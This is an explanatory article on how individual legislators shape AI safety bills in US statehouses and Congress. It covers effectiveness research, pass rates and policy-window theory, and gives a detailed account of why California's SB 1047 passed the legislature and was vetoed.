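# How individual legislators shape AI safety law, and why their bills pass or fail

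## What can one legislator do to a bill, and what usually decides its fate?

AI safety legislation requires companies to assess, disclose or limit the severe risks of the AI systems they build. In the United States, most of it has come from the states. California and New York have enacted laws on the most capable models, while Congress has not yet voted on a comparable bill. A bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it and guides it through the legislature (California's official term is "author"). Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored the California law, and Alex Bores sponsored New York's in the State Assembly.

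A bill's sponsor settles the first text, chooses allies, decides which amendments to accept and can drop the bill at any point. Other people control nearly everything else. Committee chairs decide how friendly a hearing the bill gets, appropriations committees can stop it over its cost, chamber leaders control the calendar, and a governor or president can veto it if it passes. Most bills never get that far, because the session ends before anyone has voted to pass or reject them.

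### What the sponsor controls

Outside groups often write much of a bill, but the sponsor decides what goes in it, and every later negotiation starts from that text. Choosing allies matters almost as much. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, report that Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired a US Senate committee in 2023 and 2024, had 15 of his bills become law. Leaving aside measures to name post offices, all of those bills had at least one Republican cosponsor.

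A sponsor can also win votes by accepting amendments, though these may weaken the bill. Talerico (2025), in *This bill has been hailed a 'landmark' victory for California YIMBYs*, followed Wiener's SB 79, which allows mid-rise homes near transit stops. Two earlier attempts had failed before reaching the Senate floor. On the third, Wiener got past two hostile committee chairs, kept floor votes open while he looked for missing members, and negotiated more than a dozen amendments to win over lawmakers from areas that resisted development. His supporters credited his command of procedure. His critics said that he had bent the capitol's norms and that the amendments might leave the law too weak for builders to use. Both can be right, since a sponsor who is short of votes has little to offer except changes to the bill.

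A sponsor can also delay or drop a bill. California's legislature meets in two-year sessions, so a sponsor who lacks votes in the first year can often hold the bill for the second and avoid a recorded defeat. A sponsor who thinks the amendments have gone too far can let the bill die.

### The route through a statehouse

California has been the main testing ground for AI safety bills, and its procedure is fairly typical. A bill can die or change at each of these points.

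1. Assignment. The Senate's Rules Committee picks the committee that will hear a Senate bill, and no committee may act for 30 days after introduction and printing, according to the California State Senate's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*. A bill that goes to two policy committees has two chairs to satisfy.
2. Policy committee. Staff write an analysis, which typically lists the organisations for and against. Members can then pass the bill, pass it with amendments, put it aside or vote it down. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* notes that passage takes a majority of the committee's whole membership, so an absent member has the same effect as a "no".
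3. Appropriations committee. About 80 percent of bills also go to a committee that looks at their cost to the state, as California Globe reports. It can ask for amendments, pass the bill or hold it on the "suspense file", a list of bills that wait for a later hearing. A bill that stays on the file is dead for the session, and its opponents need never argue against it on the merits.
4. Floor vote. An ordinary bill needs 21 of the 40 senators or 41 of the 80 Assembly members. An urgency bill, which takes effect at once, needs 27 senators. Members can still ask the sponsor for changes at this stage, as Housing California's *Lifecycle of a Bill* points out.
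5. The other house. The whole sequence repeats. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, and if it refuses, three members from each house try to agree on a version in a conference committee.
6. The governor, who can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The usual limit is 12 days. After a session adjourns the governor has 30, and by California Globe's figures about 1,000 bills to get through in that time. The legislature can override a veto within 60 days with two-thirds of each house.

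The decisive stage is different in other places. In New York, the governor can negotiate after a bill passes, and sign it once legislators agree to pass changes to it (a "chapter amendment"). In the European Union, the Commission drafts the laws, and a member of the European Parliament called the rapporteur leads the work of amending them.

Legislators rarely vote a bill down. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of legislation on labelling AI-generated content, covered 32 state documents and ten federal bills. Six of the state measures became law and none of the federal ones did. Most of the failures happened because the legislative period ended, which automatically kills every pending bill but leaves the sponsor free to reintroduce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes a similar situation in North Carolina, where two AI bills with enforcement provisions sat in committee and legislators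 had not voted either of them down. An opponent can often stop a bill by getting its hearing postponed, without having to win an argument against it.

### The route through Congress

Federal bills face similar hurdles, and far fewer become law. Committee chairs don't have to schedule a hearing. A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders largely control. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it. In 2023 and 2024, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, and Volden and Wiseman count fewer than one law for every two members, so about 2 percent or less of those bills became law.

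Even committee chairs saw an average of only 1.05 of their own bills become law, the lowest rate since the series began in 1973. Volden and Wiseman blame mid-1990s reforms that moved power from committees to party leaders. So a sympathetic chair helps the sponsor of a federal AI bill but is nowhere near enough to get it passed.

Many members therefore skip the full route and get their language into a law that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation or a spending bill. A count of stand-alone laws misses bills enacted this way. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in those two years. One passed the House and none became law under its own number, but 11 were largely incorporated into other laws. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, did the same with ten of his 30 bills while in the minority. Peters's Digital Defense Content Provenance Act, which relates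 to how people verify digital media, also became law this way.

### Six features that separate a strong bill from a weak one

Bills change so often on these routes that a title or number is a poor guide to what a law requires. Successive versions differ mainly in six features.

- Who the law covers. Legislators draw the line by training cost, by company revenue or by a compute threshold, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
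- Any duty of care or limit on release. Some bills only make a company publish what it does, while others tell it how careful to be. Virginia's HB 2094, as Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, summarise it, would have required "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The governor vetoed it.
- Audits. A New York bill, S 1169, would forbid anyone to use a high-risk AI system that had not passed an independent audit. Without a clause of this kind the state mostly relies on the company's word.
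- The incident deadline, meaning how soon a developer must tell a public authority about a serious safety failure. A 72-hour limit forces a company to report while it is still finding out what happened, and a 15-day limit lets it investigate first.
- The maximum penalty. A cap of $1 million could ruin a start-up. A company with tens of billions in revenue could pay it without noticing.
- The enforcer. If only the attorney general can sue, enforcement depends on one office's staff and priorities. A private right of action opens the courts to anyone the law protects.

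An amendment can leave five of these unchanged and still make the bill ineffective by changing the sixth. For example, even the strictest duty of care binds nobody if the compute threshold is higher than any existing model reaches.

### How often AI bills pass

The best-known count of state AI bills comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that argues for a single national standard in place of state laws and so has an interest in making state activity look large. Broadband Breakfast reports CCIA's count for 2025 as 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives almost the same numbers, though MultiState also has a stake in the subject because it tracks legislation for paying clients. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for an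 earlier year, from the first wave of bills after the release of ChatGPT.

| Count | Year | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, in Broadband Breakfast | 2025 | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 | 16% |
| Hatz and colleagues | 2023 | 191 | 14 | 7% |

The shares are bills passed divided by bills introduced. MultiState gives 10 percent for 2025, which looks like a mistake. The true rate for that year is probably a little above 12 percent, because MultiState counts New York's paired Senate and Assembly bills twice when legislators introduce them but only once when they pass. MultiState also says that less than 15 percent of all state bills become law on average, so AI bills are about as likely to pass as other state bills.

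But these trackers define AI bills very broadly. MultiState includes study committees, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. Of its 136 laws, 65 deal with deepfakes and only 26 place a specific duty on a private company that builds or uses AI. Of those 26, 21 apply only to a single profession or use, such as mental-health chatbots. Bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI across many kinds of decisions, all failed in 2025.

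The National Conference of State Legislatures, the legislatures' own association, has a lower total, which Gluck and colleagues put at 1,033 bills for 2025. They found that 295 of these bills set obligations for industry and 685 did not. They don't explain why the two figures fall 53 short of the total. Dividing MultiState's 26 laws by those 295 bills gives a pass rate of around 9 percent. This is only a rough guide because it mixes two trackers, but it suggests that putting duties on industry lowers a bill's chances somewhat without making passage hopeless.

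A narrower set of bills shows the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI development or use. Gluck and colleagues' supplement to it lists 20 bills with direct implications for industry that had passed both chambers by October 2025. Governors had signed 11 and were still considering nine. The supplement calls all 20 "enacted", but a bill that has passed both chambers can still be vetoed, as California's SB 1047 was in 2024.

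None of this gives a base rate for bills on frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. These bills account for 2.9 percent of the forum's category labels, which is six or seven bills, and a separate "AI safety" label accounts for another 5.4 percent. Two of the frontier-model bills, Wiener's SB 53 and Bores's RAISE Act, had cleared both chambers. That high success rate is not a reliable guide to other bills, because both had determined sponsors in large states where the sponsor's own party held the majority.

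A bill's subject affects its chances of passing. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found that 13 of 64 bills (20 percent) on the state's own use of AI had passed. Companies have less reason to oppose such bills. These bills may also explain part of a partisan gap in Gluck and colleagues' data, where Republicans sponsored 25 percent of the bills introduced but 41 percent of those enacted. Government oversight and strategy made up 43 percent of Republican bills and 27 percent of Democratic ones.

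### What research on effective lawmakers has found

Base rates treat all sponsors alike. Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, the political scientists who direct the Center for Effective Lawmaking, have spent years measuring how much sponsors differ. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology* sets out how. For every member of Congress since 1973 it counts the bills that the member sponsored and how many reached each of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and law. It sorts them into commemorative bills (weight 1), substantive bills (weight 5) and bills both substantive and significant (weight 10). The score of member *i* in a chamber of *N* is

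$$LES_i=\frac{N}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\frac{C_{is}+5B_{is}+10G_{is}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(C_{js}+5B_{js}+10G_{js}\right)}$$

where *C*, *B* and *G* are the numbers of commemorative, substantive and significant bills that reached stage *s*. Each fraction is the member's share of everything the chamber did at that stage, and the factor *N*/5 makes the average score 1. Suppose that a 40-member chamber passes laws with a total weight of 600. A significant law then adds 8 × 10/600, or about 0.13, to its sponsor's score at the final stage, and a law that renames a bridge adds about 0.01. Since 2021 members have also received credit when a substantial part of their text becomes law inside someone else's bill.

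A legislator's position matters a great deal, and sponsors outside the majority start at a heavy disadvantage in the House but a mild one in the Senate. In the House of 2023 and 2024, Volden and Wiseman report average effectiveness scores of 0.55 for the minority party, 1.44 for the majority and 2.47 for committee chairs. The Senate's averages were closer together, at 0.88, 1.11 and 1.51. This fits the conclusion of *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2018) that the Senate is the more egalitarian and individualistic chamber.

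Peter Bucchianeri, working with Volden and Wiseman, extended the same scoring method to 97 state chambers and about 1.8 million bills. Other things equal, members of the majority party score 58 percent higher than those in the minority, and committee chairs score higher still. Each extra term adds about 3 percent, with the first three terms mattering most. Moderates score higher than members at the ideological extremes. The majority's advantage grows when the parties are far apart ideologically and when its margin of seats is thin.

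Some of this surely reflects selection, because leaders may give committees to members who were already good at passing bills. But a legislator's score tends to persist from one term to the next even when control of the chamber changes hands, so skill matters too. The Center tries to separate the two by predicting each member's score from party status, seniority and chair positions, and it rates a member "above expectations" if the actual score reaches one and a half times the prediction. By this standard, passing an AI bill through California's Democratic legislature is weaker evidence of skill for a veteran Democrat than for a newcomer or a minority-party member. Skill also seems to carry over to Congress, where Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?*, found that highly effective legislators from the more professional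 statehouses outperformed their colleagues. This bears on Wiener's prospects after his election to the US House in November 2026.

For recent Congresses, the Center decides whether a bill is "significant" mainly by how much attention it got in the political press. This matters a lot for AI safety, because a much-discussed AI bill would earn its sponsor the top weight in the scores even if it was unwise or amendments had gutted it.

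### Windows and entrepreneurs

Effectiveness scores describe people, so they reveal little about why the same person's bill fails one year and passes the next. The standard account of timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: the problems competing for attention, the policy ideas that specialists have developed, and the politics of the moment, such as elections and public mood. Occasionally they meet in a "policy window", which is usually brief. People who invest heavily in a change, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, use the window to attach their preferred solution to a problem that has people's attention. They can be sponsors, lobbyists or academics. Since a window may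 close before anyone can write a decent bill, it helps to have the text ready.

Kingdon was explaining how issues get onto the agenda, and AI got there quickly. AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local elected officials in both years and found that support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Laws followed much more slowly. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews later work that explains this gap by splitting Kingdon's policy window in two. In the agenda window, an entrepreneur joins a problem to a proposal. Then, in the decision window, someone has to build a majority for the proposal and get it past those with a veto, which takes bargaining and perhaps different people. Most AI safety bills reach this second window and stall there.

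Public support has not been enough to open that second window. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development, but Congress had still not acted. Signé reports a finding by Schiff that may help explain why: public attention on social media influenced the congressional agenda when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

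Weak evidence suggests that preparation and timing matter. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites an earlier finding that states with AI study committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws, although states already inclined to legislate may be the ones that set up committees. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast policy, found that the models predicted passage better when researchers gave them the events that came before a bill, as one would expect if timing matters.

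Kingdon's theory fits any outcome too easily, because after a bill passes an analyst can always conclude that a window must have been open. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms loosely and measure them inconsistently. Signé notes research showing that whether a crisis opens a window depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it and how clear the causes of the harm are. The theory is most useful for asking what changed, and when, between a sponsor's failed attempt and the successful one.

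### Four meanings of success

Enactment is the simplest measure of success and the one that trackers count, but a bill can lose much of its substance before it passes. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's Responsible AI Governance Act, which Texas enacted in 2025, counts the same as SB 53 in a table of bills passed. MultiState notes that the final version had dropped many of its duties on private companies and applied them only to government.

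A second test is how much of the bill's substance survived, measured by comparing the first and last versions on the six features. Sponsors and critics often judge the same changes differently. A sponsor who gives up audits to save incident reporting may regard the trade as the whole achievement, while an advocate who cared mainly about audits will call it a defeat.

A bill can also succeed by being copied. Volden and Wiseman, in *Legislative Effectiveness*, describe the states as laboratories whose successful policies spread while the failures disappear. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems, are a recent case. Within six months in 2026, Virginia ordered a study of the idea, Connecticut set up a pilot with up to five such bodies, and California passed SB 813, a full framework for designating them. The dates alone cannot show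 who copied whom, since legislators in several states may get the same draft from one outside group. Even a vetoed bill can supply the text for another state's law or for the same sponsor's next attempt.

The last outcome, a change in what developers do, is the hardest to establish. Enactment leaves a public record, but showing that a law changed a company's conduct requires comparing that conduct with what the company would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already publishes a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks, and a new law then requires one. The developer's conduct doesn't change on the day the law takes effect. The law would make a difference later if it stopped the company from dropping the framework under competitive pressure.

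## Why did California's SB 1047 pass the legislature and then fail?

California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to publish a safety framework and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them. Both houses passed the bill comfortably in August 2024, after Scott Wiener had cut much of it to satisfy critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

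### From outline to veto

In September 2023, near the end of that year's legislative session, Wiener introduced SB 294, a short outline of what an AI safety law might contain, so that companies and researchers could comment before he wrote the full bill. He introduced that bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored it, which in California means that outside groups formally back a bill and help to draft and promote it.

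The votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which reproduces the legislature's log of actions on the bill.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
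| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Some accounts give the last Senate vote as 29–9. The log lists it as 30–9, with a reference to page 5639 of the Senate's journal, and Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, also gives 30–9. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) has a similar error in the Assembly vote, giving 49–15 where the log has 48–16.

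The bill was less secure than its early votes suggested. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that in Senate Appropriations all five Democrats voted yes and both Republicans cast no vote. Three Republicans also cast no vote in the Assembly's privacy committee, according to Open States. Between May and late August, the noes in the Senate rose from one to nine, even though Wiener had weakened the bill. The ayes fell by only two, so most of the new opponents had probably not voted in May.

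Most of the argument over SB 1047 took place in letters and private negotiation, and little of it on the floor. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists 15 minutes of debate in the Assembly on 28 August and two minutes in the Senate the next day. The privacy committee's hearing in June lasted 55 minutes.

Newsom received the bill on 9 September. The session had ended, so legislators could no longer change the text, and he could only accept or reject it. Overriding his veto would have taken 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, six short of the number needed there.

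### What the first version required

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, even if its developer had used less computing power. Wiener later removed the benchmark provision.

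The harms in question were extreme. They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other threats of comparable severity.

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the finished model would be able to enable one of these harms, or come close to it. If so, the developer certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. After training,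 it tested the model and tried again to make the determination. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

A coalition of industry associations called this a catch-22, because a developer could not know what a model was capable of until it had trained it. Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied in their analysis for the April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that the bill required a developer only to decide *whether* it could make the determination. Most developers would conclude that they could not, and could then train the model with the safeguards in place. The staff were right about the text, but they conceded that parts of it were "arguably overly vague". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but wanted it tougher, and asked Wiener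 to drop the $500 million floor and make outside audits compulsory.

The table compares the introduced bill with the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), on the six features that usually determine how strong a bill is.

| Feature | Introduced, February | Final, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Over 10^26 operations, or similar capability | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost |
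| Duty or limit on release | "Reasonable assurance"; no release at unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care"; same limit on release |
| Audits | Outside auditors "as appropriate" | Outside audit every year from 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost without labour, then 30% | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, and only after harm or imminent risk |
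| Enforcer | Attorney general, advised by a new state office | Attorney general |

The audit duty became much firmer as the bill changed, and the incident deadline stayed the same. Wiener made his main concessions on coverage, the standard of care and when the state could impose a fine.

### Changes before August

The bill went through ten amended versions. Between April and June, Wiener dropped the benchmark clause and added the $100 million cost threshold, which no agency could lower. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used that threshold to reassure start-ups, pointing out in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the bill applied only to models using roughly ten times as much computing power as any that then existed.

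The same committee made its own changes in June. It removed the exemption for developers who could rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. Every covered developer now had to write a protocol, which resolved the catch-22 complaint. The committee also added mandatory audits, initially set to start in 2028, and let a state office revise the compute threshold from 2027, because its staff did not expect 10^26 to remain the right number. They wrote that a model trained with a tenth of that compute might one day be dangerous, and that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless.

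Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, worried the staff more. Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the original threshold. Below that, the original developer was responsible for what the modified model could do. But behaviour can change with very little extra training. The staff cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to have an effect after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is some 65 million times less data. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification below the fine-tuning threshold. Their only answer was to let the state revise the threshold as evidence came in.

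### The amendments of 15 August

The largest set of concessions came when the bill reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin described them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He credited "stakeholders" in industry, academia and open-source development without naming any, so only some of the changes can be traced to a particular critic.

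The clearest case is the limit on enforcement before harm. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee, on 23 July, saying it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to drop what it called "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" and rely on deterrence, so that developers would choose their own precautions and be held responsible for the results. The newspaper also reports that Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account.

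Before the change, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, such as a missing protocol. Afterwards, a fine required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, since the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction. The introduced bill had expressly limited injunctions to cases of harm or imminent risk, but the final text dropped that limit. Calvin argued that the ordinary law on injunctions would have the same effect, because a court grants one only to prevent irreparable injury.

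Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' certificates, issued guidance, accredited auditors and charged fees to fund itself. Calvin said this was because critics feared excessive overhead. The existing Government Operations Agency would instead revise the compute threshold, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors, overseen by a Board of Frontier Models enlarged from five members to nine. The state would lose a specialist regulator, but developers would have to publish redacted versions of the protocols and audit reports that they previously would have sent only to the division.

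The August amendments also removed the perjury penalty. Bustamante attributes the amendments as a whole to industry advice, but nobody has claimed responsibility for this one. Executives would instead sign a "statement of compliance" for the attorney general. The change probably helped the bill's reputation more than it reduced anyone's legal risk, because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood and existing law already prohibited submitting false documents to a public agency.

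Amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin said this was because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody could foresee every harm, which had been a common complaint from developers. Because an assurance concerns the result, a developer whose model caused a disaster would have had trouble arguing that its protocol had provided one. Under the new standard, which concerned conduct, a developer that tested thoroughly and missed something unforeseeable would have had a good defence. Under the final text, courts would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. California law already made people liable for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care, so the bill mainly added a state enforcer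 and duties that applied before anything went wrong.

The last of the five main changes was for open-source developers, who build on models that anyone can download and modify. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that figure. In practice this exempted nearly every start-up and university. Read literally, the final definition of a "derivative" leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even though the privacy committee had worried specifically about cheap modifications. This drafting slip might not have mattered much, because the original developer still had to guard against harms that its own model materially enabled.

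Smaller amendments loosened some requirements and tightened others. Developers no longer had to publish uniform prices or specify their safety tests before training began. But the rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties. Wiener also narrowed the exception for harms caused with public information to cover only information an ordinary person could find. The exception would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable recipe.

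### A worked example: a $200 million model

Under its final text, SB 1047 covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. If a developer spent $200 million on training a model, all of it on computing, the model would meet the cost test. If $120 million of that went on salaries and data, only $80 million would count and the bill would not apply.

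The first test depends on what the money buys. Suppose that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then $200 million pays for 100 million hours, or

$$10^{8}\times 3600\times 4\times 10^{14}=1.44\times 10^{26}$$

operations, and the bill covers the model. At $3 an hour the same budget buys about 0.96 × 10^26 operations and the model just escapes.

If the bill had covered the model and the developer had committed a violation that led to harm, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the computing cost, or $20 million, for a first violation. The limit for a later violation was 30 percent, or $60 million. The developer would have faced no fine for merely failing to publish its protocol if no harm or imminent danger followed.

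Even $60 million is small next to the disasters the bill covered, since a cyberattack without mass casualties had to cause at least $500 million in damage to count. The attorney general could also sue for damages, punitive damages and legal costs, which were a larger threat to developers because none had a cap tied to computing cost.

### Who took which side

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for research that underlies modern AI, backed the bill from its first hearing. On 7 August, they and two other professors, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that no company would need a government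 agency's permission to train a model. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, also endorsed the bill.

Anthropic moved to lukewarm support for the amended bill. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described it as halfway between the original and the company's own proposal, and judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The company added that it was not certain of this and that some provisions still concerned it.

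The other large developers stayed opposed. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta thought the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle regulation and that the bill created legal uncertainty. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in 2023 that it was "vital" for companies building the most powerful models to follow safety requirements, including testing before release. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted this in their analysis. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI meant only federal requirements, but Congress was not close to passing any.

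Investors and trade groups objected more strongly. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with large AI holdings, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said Wiener was forcing developers to engage in "speculative fiction". On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that its requirements were premature and duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

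Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August, before the committee vote, and to Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker, four days later. In the second letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Rivas voted for the bill despite the letter. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker whose San Francisco seat Wiener would later seek, also criticised the bill as a danger to innovation.

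### Three explanations of the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill should have regulated models by their use rather than their size. He warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for trivial uses, and that those standards did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

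The first half of this objection is strong. The $100 million threshold was fixed, so if training became cheap, dangerous models could fall below it and only the legislature could respond. The privacy committee's staff had acknowledged this in June. The second half is weaker, because the compute threshold decided only which developers had to look for danger, and what they then had to do depended on the risks they found. Regulating by use also works poorly for this kind of harm, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use during training, and a person who wants help with a weapon will not be using it in a setting labelled high-risk.

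Newsom's objection to regulating models by size is also unlikely to be his whole reason for the veto. It implies a broader law that covers smaller models too, which most of the bill's opponents would have liked even less. And a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so he can't have found a size threshold unacceptable in itself.

Many supporters of the bill attributed the veto to industry pressure. Matt Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described the veto as coming amid "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley, and some of the language in Newsom's veto message fits that explanation. Newsom began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. But he rejected two of the industry's favourite arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no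 problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, which was the opposite of OpenAI's position. The industry was also divided, and Newsom could have signed the bill and cited Anthropic's letter as qualified support from a leading developer.

Newsom's other decisions that month don't establish why he vetoed the bill. Bustamante reports that he signed 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, mainly about deepfakes and digital likenesses. That record is equally consistent with a governor who prefers to regulate particular uses, as he claimed, and one who was happy to sign laws that placed little burden on the big developers. The companies asked for a veto in their letters, but it is much harder to show that he would have signed the bill without them.

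The third explanation is Newsom's political position. He was widely expected to run for president, and senior Democrats in Congress had made it politically easier for him to reject the bill. Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat in the House, welcomed the veto. Signing would have meant siding with Wiener and a group of academics against prominent members of his own party and most of a home-state industry. By vetoing one bill, signing many others and promising to work on the subject, he could present himself as supporting both innovation and regulation. This evidence is circumstantial, and commentators would also have attributed a decision to sign the bill to ambition.

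The best guess is that several of these reasons worked together. Newsom probably shared the companies' worry about innovation, and opposition to the bill from within his own party made it politically easier for him to act on that worry. The size objection let him reject the bill on respectable grounds without denying the risk, but it would not have led him to veto a bill he otherwise wanted.

### Why concessions reached Anthropic but not the governor

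Anthropic objected to particular clauses and sent legislators replacement wording. Wiener could accept some changes and refuse others, and both sides could see how far apart they were. Most of the other opponents raised objections that were much harder to address with amendments. No amendment to a California bill could satisfy a company that wanted a federal law, and resolving the House Democrats' complaint about the bill's basic construct would have required a different bill.

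Newsom, whose decision was final, set no public terms for signing the bill. The day after the August amendments, his spokesperson said only that he would "evaluate this bill on its merits should it reach his desk". Wiener was therefore bargaining with others, who had told him what they wanted.

Some of the concessions may have strengthened the governor's objection. The February text had covered cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones, which was closer to judging a system by its actual risks. Replacing that clause with a $100 million threshold calmed start-ups, but it also meant the bill applied to "only the most expensive and large-scale models", as Newsom complained in September. The fine-tuning threshold narrowed the bill further by leaving out people who modified a model cheaply. Keeping the original clause might not have saved the bill, since it would have lost Wiener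 votes and brought more companies into the fight. But removing it left him without a good reply to the charge that small models could be dangerous too.

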